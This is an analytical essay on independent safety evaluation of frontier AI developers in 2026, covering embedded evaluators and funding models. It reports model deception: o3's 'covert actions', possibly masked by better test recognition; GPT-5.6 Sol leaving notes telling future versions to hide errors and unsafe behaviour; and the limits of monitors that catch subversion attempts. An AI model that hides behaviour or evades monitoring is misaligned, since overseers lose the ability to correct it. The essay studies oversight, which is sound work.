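Demand is the harder problem, because the interviewees expected regulation and market pressure to drive the profession, but governments were loosening regulation at the time and a planned British AI bill was in doubt. Where regulation is absent, Groves and colleagues suggest showing clients how assurance helps them win customers and revenue. That is sensible advice for selling audits, but it also encourages auditors to see themselves as helping the client's business, which is awkward when they may have to report that a product is unsafe.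 Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common that attitude is, but the British plan relies on clients' fees and would need safeguards against it.

### Do free state tests crowd out private ones?

The American centre, with a yearly budget of $10 million, is not taking much business from private evaluators. Developers have less reason to pay for a test when a government offers one for free, with the added prestige of official testing. But if this effect were strong, private evaluators should have struggled since 2024, and Irregular and METR have each attracted at least seven times the centre's yearly budget in investment or pledged donations. They might still have grown faster without the institutes.

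The institutes may compete with private evaluators for developers' time, which is scarcer than money. A developer has only a few days before a release to support outside testers, and it may give those days to a government first. The White House's request in September shows that even two governments can compete for this time.

In other cases the state is a partner. Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, built a chemistry test called DualChem with the American centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models often answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with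 the benefit.

Scale kept the data private, and the arrangement gives the government a test it might not have had the staff to write. But it also let a company whose customers include developers help decide what counts as a dangerous chemistry question. Abdu and Jacobs worry about this kind of influence.

Other firms test in public without a government partner. Gray Swan (2026), a Pittsburgh company that does private evaluations for developers, announced a public tracker in December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chip maker NVIDIA. It says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full control of the findings. These claims come from a press release, and good publicity may be worth the cost to a firm that sells private testing. Still, the firm evidently sees room for public safety tests when the American centre has stopped publishing its own.

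Logan Koepke of the technology non-profit Upturn has the opposite worry, that private evaluators could leave the government without a clear job. He asked the Associated Press what role official testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One good answer is that the government can do classified work, which private firms cannot easily do. Another is that it can set a benchmark for everyone else, which requires publication. A private tester can compare its own range with the British one, but not with an American result that only the developer and the government have seen.

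## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026

An outside evaluator usually gets access to a model shortly before its release. By then the developer has made most of its decisions about training, and employees may have been using the model for weeks. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators watch models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees.

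### What outsiders miss

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) shows why a finished model can be hard to judge. In this study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, measured how often models took "covert actions", meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. After the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model may have become more honest or just better at recognising a test, which is the ambiguity that worries METR.

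Someone inside the company has access to more evidence. They could check how closely the training tasks resembled the test, or repeat the test on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They could also read records of the model's ordinary work for employees, which looked less like a test.

Some warning signs appear only in training. The public knows about one case because OpenAI chose to publish it. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports.

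Other evidence comes from Anthropic's unreleased models. When Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5, it estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR later put the figure at 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to unreleased models that METR could include. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with data only on public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

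Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk mainly of "verifying" or "auditing" AI companies. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather have outsiders work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what might go wrong and looking for evidence. This needs broad access, because investigators can't list in advance every record they will want to read.

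### From the September pledges to the November agreements

OpenAI had tried embedding evaluators on a small scale before anyone publicly pledged to do it. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its agent monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found. The public version was a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

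On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, saw less need for a collective effort. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes his advice that a company that is not confident a product is safe should not release it.

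On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said the money would build capacity for independent evaluation, but Accenture described it as investment "in AI safety", which could include much other work. Neither company called the figure a binding commitment. If both spend it on evaluation, the total will be far larger than METR's recent fundraising.

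On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a promise to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description mentions employee-level access, so a company could honour the accord with an ordinary outside review.

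The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a later Reuters report, explains that this was hard to resolve because information a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be important for judging a model's risks. On 14 October METR proposed that developers should let evaluators interview staff privately, publish in a timely way, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

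Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

### Anthropic's three tiers

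METR has six employees at Anthropic, with Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

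Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to redactions it thinks are unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only evaluator with this degree of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
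- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

Anthropic may give SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its review. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new evaluator, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic during the trial. Accenture's position is odd because Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's when it introduced the firm, but said in October that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

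Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he observes that a large bank gets whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Six people at Anthropic, he says, would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would still leave some things unread. Adding staff would meet that objection, but the comparison has a deeper weakness, which is that Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily, while a bank cannot send its examiners away.

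### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI gave each assessor its own subject. Apollo will send six people for four months, which is about 500 working days. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent 18 working days between them on OpenAI's premises, so Apollo will have much more time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

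1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model attempts subversion five times and OpenAI's monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that it catches none. Detecting no attempts would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

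METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the company trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can examine checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the records of OpenAI's monitoring, and sets its own priorities within the run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a further test of the monitoring system.

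Transluce will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI applies late in training, to see what they miss. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has described its terms in detail, which makes a comparison with METR's position at Anthropic possible:

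| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Systems | About the same as Anthropic's risk teams | Records needed for the agreed claims, models and periods |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves whom Apollo may interview |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports with independent conclusions |
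| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR may object in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect |

Apollo's access includes code, training data, and the model's written reasoning and rewards during training. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it may not withhold or redact material because it is unfavourable. This rule protects Apollo from open censorship, but an unfavourable record may also be a trade secret. OpenAI could then withhold it for a permitted reason, and Apollo would struggle to show that the company had a different motive.

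### The argument over employee-like access

Critics compared the November agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She asked listeners to imagine being an employee who may discuss company business only with approved colleagues.

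OpenAI replied that there is no standard for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and says they can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI is right that no standard exists, and Anthropic said the same in September. But Altman's phrase, "employee-like access", is clear without one, since an ordinary employee can message a colleague without asking permission. OpenAI's better defence is that Apollo and METR may learn more about subversion from training records than from office conversations. That would make the agreements valuable even though they fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view, and also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments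 under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

The restrictions on interviews could greatly reduce the chance that assessors hear about a serious problem. Suppose 5 of 200 employees know about one, and OpenAI approves 20 people as interviewees. Even if it chose them at random, the chance of missing all five would be about 59%. With open access, assessors would hear about the problem if any one of the five chose to speak up. Under Apollo's terms, an employee without approval can still approach the assessors, but OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. The employees with the most reason to approach an assessor may be those who least want their employer to know.

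Under a second rule, Apollo cannot publish what approved employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a team had skipped a monitoring test to meet a deadline, and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could not repeat the engineer's account unless it found proof in the records. It could still report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

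A rule like this is reasonable because employees can misremember events or misunderstand another team's work, and a careful investigator would look for a second source anyway. However, the best second source would often be messages written at the time, and the assessors cannot read Slack. The assessment therefore depends heavily on Apollo's right to report a refusal. The value of that right depends on how specific Apollo can be, because a reader learns little from a statement that OpenAI declined to confirm something about monitoring.

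The agreements also followed OpenAI's dismissal in October of three employees who worked on safety. Two of them link their dismissal to how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denies. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

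These competing accounts don't establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. The case could still affect the assessments, because employees thinking of speaking frankly to Apollo will probably have heard of it. A written guarantee that OpenAI won't punish staff for talking to assessors would help, particularly if it covered employees not on the approved list.

### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition because it pays for its work with donations. The operational condition is harder to meet because METR's embedded staff now use Anthropic's offices, computers and internal tools, and would lose them if the arrangement ended.

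Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest because Anthropic pays for its work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds, but no such system exists yet. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, since its annual revenue is about $70 billion and even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of that.

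Accenture has more to lose from its other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and that the two companies would form a joint business group to help clients adopt it. If Faculty found Claude unsafe, Accenture, its parent company, would have to explain this to clients it had advised to use Claude. The agreement lets Accenture evaluate other developers too, which would make its evaluation business less dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture would still have an interest in Claude's success.

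Anthropic currently has an unusually strong interest in good news because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) mentions these preparations in its account of METR's work. A finding that would once have caused Anthropic some embarrassment could now lower its share price. METR gets none of the proceeds of the sale, but Anthropic's staff may face more pressure to dispute a finding or redact the evidence for it.

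Apollo sells a monitoring product, and one of its tasks at OpenAI is to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect subversion. A critical report could advertise the need for better monitoring but could also offend a possible customer, so this conflict of interest might bias Apollo in either direction. Apollo could reduce the problem by stating in its reports whether OpenAI or OpenAI's competitors buy the product.

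Apollo also helped develop the training method that lowered o3's rate of covert actions. If OpenAI used a version of that method on the models Apollo is now assessing, Apollo will have to judge whether its own idea worked as intended or merely taught the models to hide their behaviour. Few people understand the method better than Apollo's researchers, but researchers who had no part in developing it should check that part of the assessment.

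Goodfire's role differs most from an auditor's. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since Goodfire will help the company's researchers debug their training runs. This work is useful if Goodfire finds faults and OpenAI corrects them, but a firm that helps to fix a training run is poorly placed to certify that the run went well. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of good motives. It is also some evidence of independence, though Goodfire may hope for another offer.

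METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Thieves might also find an evaluator easier to attack than a developer. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a part of its network that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. The developers therefore have a legitimate reason to control laptops and documents, though that reason does not justify controlling which conclusions METR publishes.

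The companies also choose their evaluators, and may be tempted to pick lenient ones. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can judge the quality of an investigation. She adds that competitors, who rarely share details privately, could then learn which safety practices work, and that scientists with no stake in a company's growth could help set standards. All three benefits depend on what the companies allow evaluators to publish.

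### What the first reports could show

On 5 November, METR published its study of the speed of Anthropic's research and a review of part of the company's August risk report. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described this work as separate from the embedded programme. The older terms were less favourable to METR because they let Anthropic redact any non-public information, while the October agreement limits redactions to narrow categories. Under the older terms, METR could still say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

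Anthropic made extensive use of its right to remove material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

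That interpretation is uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate and that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speedup, though it warned that the 80% figure was very rough. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought and partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. The poll result would have been alarming without this assessment, which shows what an evaluator adds to raw access.

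McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was studying. His argument is strongest for technical methods that a competitor could copy. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR reported that it saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months but was not confident about this. The public can't examine the basis for a conclusion that matters a great deal to anyone planning for the coming year. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the redacted evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it agrees with METR.

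The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contains a more pointed disagreement. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

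Anthropic responded by promising its own analysis of where it stands relative to its policy. METR can contradict the company in public, which most outside evaluators could not do a year earlier, but a METR finding that a threshold has been crossed would not bind Anthropic.

OpenAI's programme will take longer to judge. Apollo did not give a start date, but even if its team began on the day of the announcement, the four months would last until mid-March 2027.

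### The other signatories

Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot study of internal agents about six months before signing the White House Accord. xAI did not, although METR lists it among the companies that have provided access and free computing for its work. Neither the pilot nor this support required evaluators to be based inside the companies. The accord refers loosely to auditors or evaluators, so Google and Meta could plausibly satisfy it by repeating the pilot, and xAI by hiring a firm for a short review. Someone would need the authority to enforce a stricter reading.

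## What older audit industries show about who pays

A law or accord can require a developer to hire an auditor but still let it choose a lenient one. Accountants, credit-rating agencies and pollution auditors have long worked under such arrangements, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### When an honest report pays

Suppose an auditor is checking a firm that has broken the rules. If the auditor passes the firm anyway, it is more likely to keep the client, and it can save money by skipping tests. It also risks a penalty if someone finds out. An honest report pays better when

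q × L > d × V + s

Here q is the chance that someone catches a false report, and L is the auditor's resulting loss, including fines and lost future work. V is the future profit that depends on pleasing the client, d is how much an honest but unfavorable report raises the chance of losing that profit, and s is what the auditor saves by skipping tests.

Suppose V is $100,000, d is 60%, s is $10,000 and L is $500,000. Leniency is then worth $70,000 to the auditor (0.6 × $100,000 + $10,000). If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected penalty is $25,000, so lying is more profitable. Honesty is more profitable only if that chance exceeds 14% ($70,000 ÷ $500,000).

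Three reforms change different parts of this sum:

- **Random assignment.** If an outside body picks the auditor, an honest report no longer costs it the client, so d falls to zero. Leniency is then worth only the $10,000 saved on tests, and a 5% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. The firm could still offer a bribe, but it would have to pay more than $15,000.
- **Fixed pay from a common pool.** The firm can no longer withhold the fee or offer a larger one for a better report. The fee must cover the cost of the tests, or honest auditors will lose money on every job. A generous fee also raises L, because an auditor who loses its licence gives up more.
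- **Repeat checks.** If someone re-tests 20% of the auditor's work and always detects a lie, the expected penalty rises to $100,000. That outweighs the $70,000 gain even when the client chooses the auditor. With random assignment as well, the bribe would have to exceed $90,000.

Repeat checks look sufficient in this example only because V counts a single client. An auditor known to be lenient may also attract other firms that want an easy pass. If that triples V, leniency is worth $190,000, and checking one report in five no longer deters it.

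### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit, which they bought from a private firm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

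The old system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Given the low fees, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

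The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. Each plant in the new system was given a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced, typically within about ten days, to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, testing for the same pollutants in the same places.

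In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, which they measured by comparing each auditor's readings with the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

For comparison, the colleges also re-measured some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than the re-checks to show compliance.

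Under the new system, that gap shrank by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, and suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's, mainly because they discharged cleaner water. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings,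 the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. How the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report could bring a heavy penalty, so better audits would probably have achieved little under a regulator that never punished anyone.

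The trial tested the reforms as a package, so its results don't separate the effects of random assignment, the source or level of pay, and the re-checks. The sample was too small to test each reform separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some to be weak alone. Paying auditors from a central pool, for example, does little good if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

The accuracy bonus began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the bonus started, while the other group's reports stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, but it wasn't randomly assigned, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump.

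The researchers tentatively estimated that, per plant, the reform cost $1,300 and brought $7,300 in benefits. They warned that the effect could fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks across the state in 2015. The trial's funder, 3ie, thinks this was possible partly because regulators, industry and auditors all agreed that the old system was failing. Plants now pay the fixed fee themselves, but in the trial the fees came from a pool of money raised for the study. The trial therefore did not test a pool financed by the audited firms, which reformers propose for AI.

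India's 2025 national audit rules adopt only some of this. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random selection of auditors and a ban on conflicts of interest. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. Nearly half the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be few people to act on what the auditors find.

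### Credit ratings and the effect of competition

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to default. Investors can read the ratings for free, so few have a reason to pay for them, and the borrower usually pays instead. Borrowers want high ratings because they can then borrow more cheaply. Regulators strengthened the demand for ratings by using them to limit which investments banks, insurers and pension funds could hold.

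Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from home loans that later failed. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that the market "penalizes quality". The firms that assembled these securities wanted the highest rating with the smallest cushion against losses, so they hired the agency that required the least cushion.

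At one rating agency, at least, the errors were not all due to ignorance, because some staff could see more than the ratings showed. Duflo and colleagues cite research on that agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by a bundle of debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

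More competition might improve ratings, since investors could then ignore a careless agency. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this on ordinary corporate bonds, a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated. Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, which allowed a comparison between them.

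Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings tracked the bonds' market prices less closely and became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safer "investment grade" ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

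Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict. They found that companies' accounts predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong. They also found no sign that Fitch's growth followed booms in borrowing or profits. These checks make competition a plausible cause, though they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

In the model, competition can make leniency more attractive in two ways. A client that can turn to a third agency can more easily punish an honest report, which raises d. An agency that expects lower future profits also has less to lose from a ruined reputation, which lowers L. If developers could choose freely among AI evaluators, having more evaluators would therefore add capacity but also give developers a better chance of finding a lenient one.

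The two older agencies had few competitors and valuable reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues still conclude from recent American history that reporting does not stay reliable without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

### Arthur Andersen and the overseer that followed

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its true finances. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars by selling it consulting services. In the usual account, summarised by Tech Policy Press, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed soon afterwards.

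Consulting raises V, because a client that dismisses its auditor may cancel the consulting contract too. If the auditor in the example also expects $400,000 in consulting profit, leniency is worth $310,000, and honesty is more profitable than leniency only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 62%. Accenture has a similar mix of interests because it evaluates Anthropic's Claude and also helps clients adopt it.

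Andersen's fate also shows that a huge potential loss does not guarantee honesty. A firm has far more to lose from a scandal than from the departure of one client. But the partner who manages that client may depend on it for most of his income and standing, and he may expect to retire before anyone discovers the problem. The relevant V and L are therefore those of the person who signs the report.

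In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private non-profit decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects samples of those firms' audits, and investigates and fines the firms. Public companies fund most of its work through a compulsory fee. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit.

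These changes raised q and L and reduced the part of V that came from consulting, but d changed little because each company still hires and pays its own auditor. A committee of the company's directors now chooses the auditor, which gives executives less control over the choice. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require it. Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI auditors.

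### German boiler inspection

A boiler explosion at a Mannheim brewery in 1865 killed one man and injured four other people. *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015) attributes the accident to a shortage of water, excessive pressure and poor maintenance. The following January, boiler owners founded an association to inspect their equipment. According to TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine*, they followed the example of a similar association in Manchester.

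Other German cities copied the idea, and the associations eventually became the inspection companies known as TÜV. An umbrella organisation formed in 1873 issued the first standards for building and maintaining boilers, according to DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained*. The associations later also inspected lifts, power stations and cars, partly on the state's behalf. Karnofsky predicted a similar sequence for AI, with private inspectors and standards first and a public role later.

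TÜV Rheinland, one of these companies, reports that Germany had 60,000 boilers and 18 explosions in 1879, and 140,000 boilers and 14 explosions twenty years later. The rate fell from 3 explosions per 10,000 boilers to 1. Better materials and designs could explain part of the improvement, and the figures come from a company celebrating its own history. Still, the inspections probably helped, since they could find faults like those that caused the Mannheim explosion.

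Boiler owners paid for these inspections but avoided the problems of Gujarat, partly because the engineers worked for an association of owners. An individual owner who disliked a report could not easily replace them. Owners also had good reason to want the truth, since a faulty boiler could wreck their own factories. In Gujarat, much of the harm from a plant's waste fell on people downstream.

AI developers share some of the boiler owners' interests. A company suffers if a thief steals its model or an AI agent damages its systems, so it has reason to want a frank report on its security. But if the model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people outside the company. So a developer's willingness to pay for an honest security test is poor evidence that it would pay for equally honest tests of every danger.

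The German system also changed when a 2002 ordinance opened much of the inspection market to competition, giving owners more choice of inspector. TÜV inspectors had certified a dam in Brazil that collapsed in 2019 and killed hundreds of people. The disaster does not prove that the method of payment was at fault, but the success of the early associations does not guarantee that every inspection sold under the TÜV name is reliable.

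### A common fund for AI assessments

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that each leading AI developer pay a small share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%, into a common fund. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. Koivula and Tlaie compare that with what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

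An independent non-profit would run the fund and select and pay the assessors. It would decide who qualified and which methods were acceptable, with advice from industry, academics and other non-profits. An assessor could work with the same company only for a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

If five developers each paid $30 million a year, the fund would receive $150 million a year. That is about twice what METR recently raised in pledges over six months, and 15 times the American testing centre's budget. Brundage and colleagues list similar options, including pools run by a regulator, industry levies, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in sensitive work. They think even a small levy could pay for many more audits, but they do not recommend a particular funding model because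 there is little evidence on how well each works.

| Source of money | Who chooses the assessor | Likely source of bias | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer directly | The developer | Hope of another contract | The developer hires someone else |
| Philanthropy | Usually the assessor and developer together | Need for continued access | Donors lose interest |
| Voluntary common fund | The fund | Pressure from its main contributors | Contributors withdraw |
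| Compulsory levy | A regulator or independent body | Lobbying of that body | Legislators repeal the levy |
| State budget | The government | The government's wish to help its own industry | Budget cuts |

The voluntary fund's main weakness is that developers can leave. Suppose the five contribute $150 million in total, including $50 million from the largest contributor. If that developer objects to a report and withdraws, the fund loses a third of its income. The fund's managers would know this when they chose assessors, even if the assessors never thought about it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money and convene the founding members, which would give the developers' association a lot of influence at the start. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal, but it would require a law.

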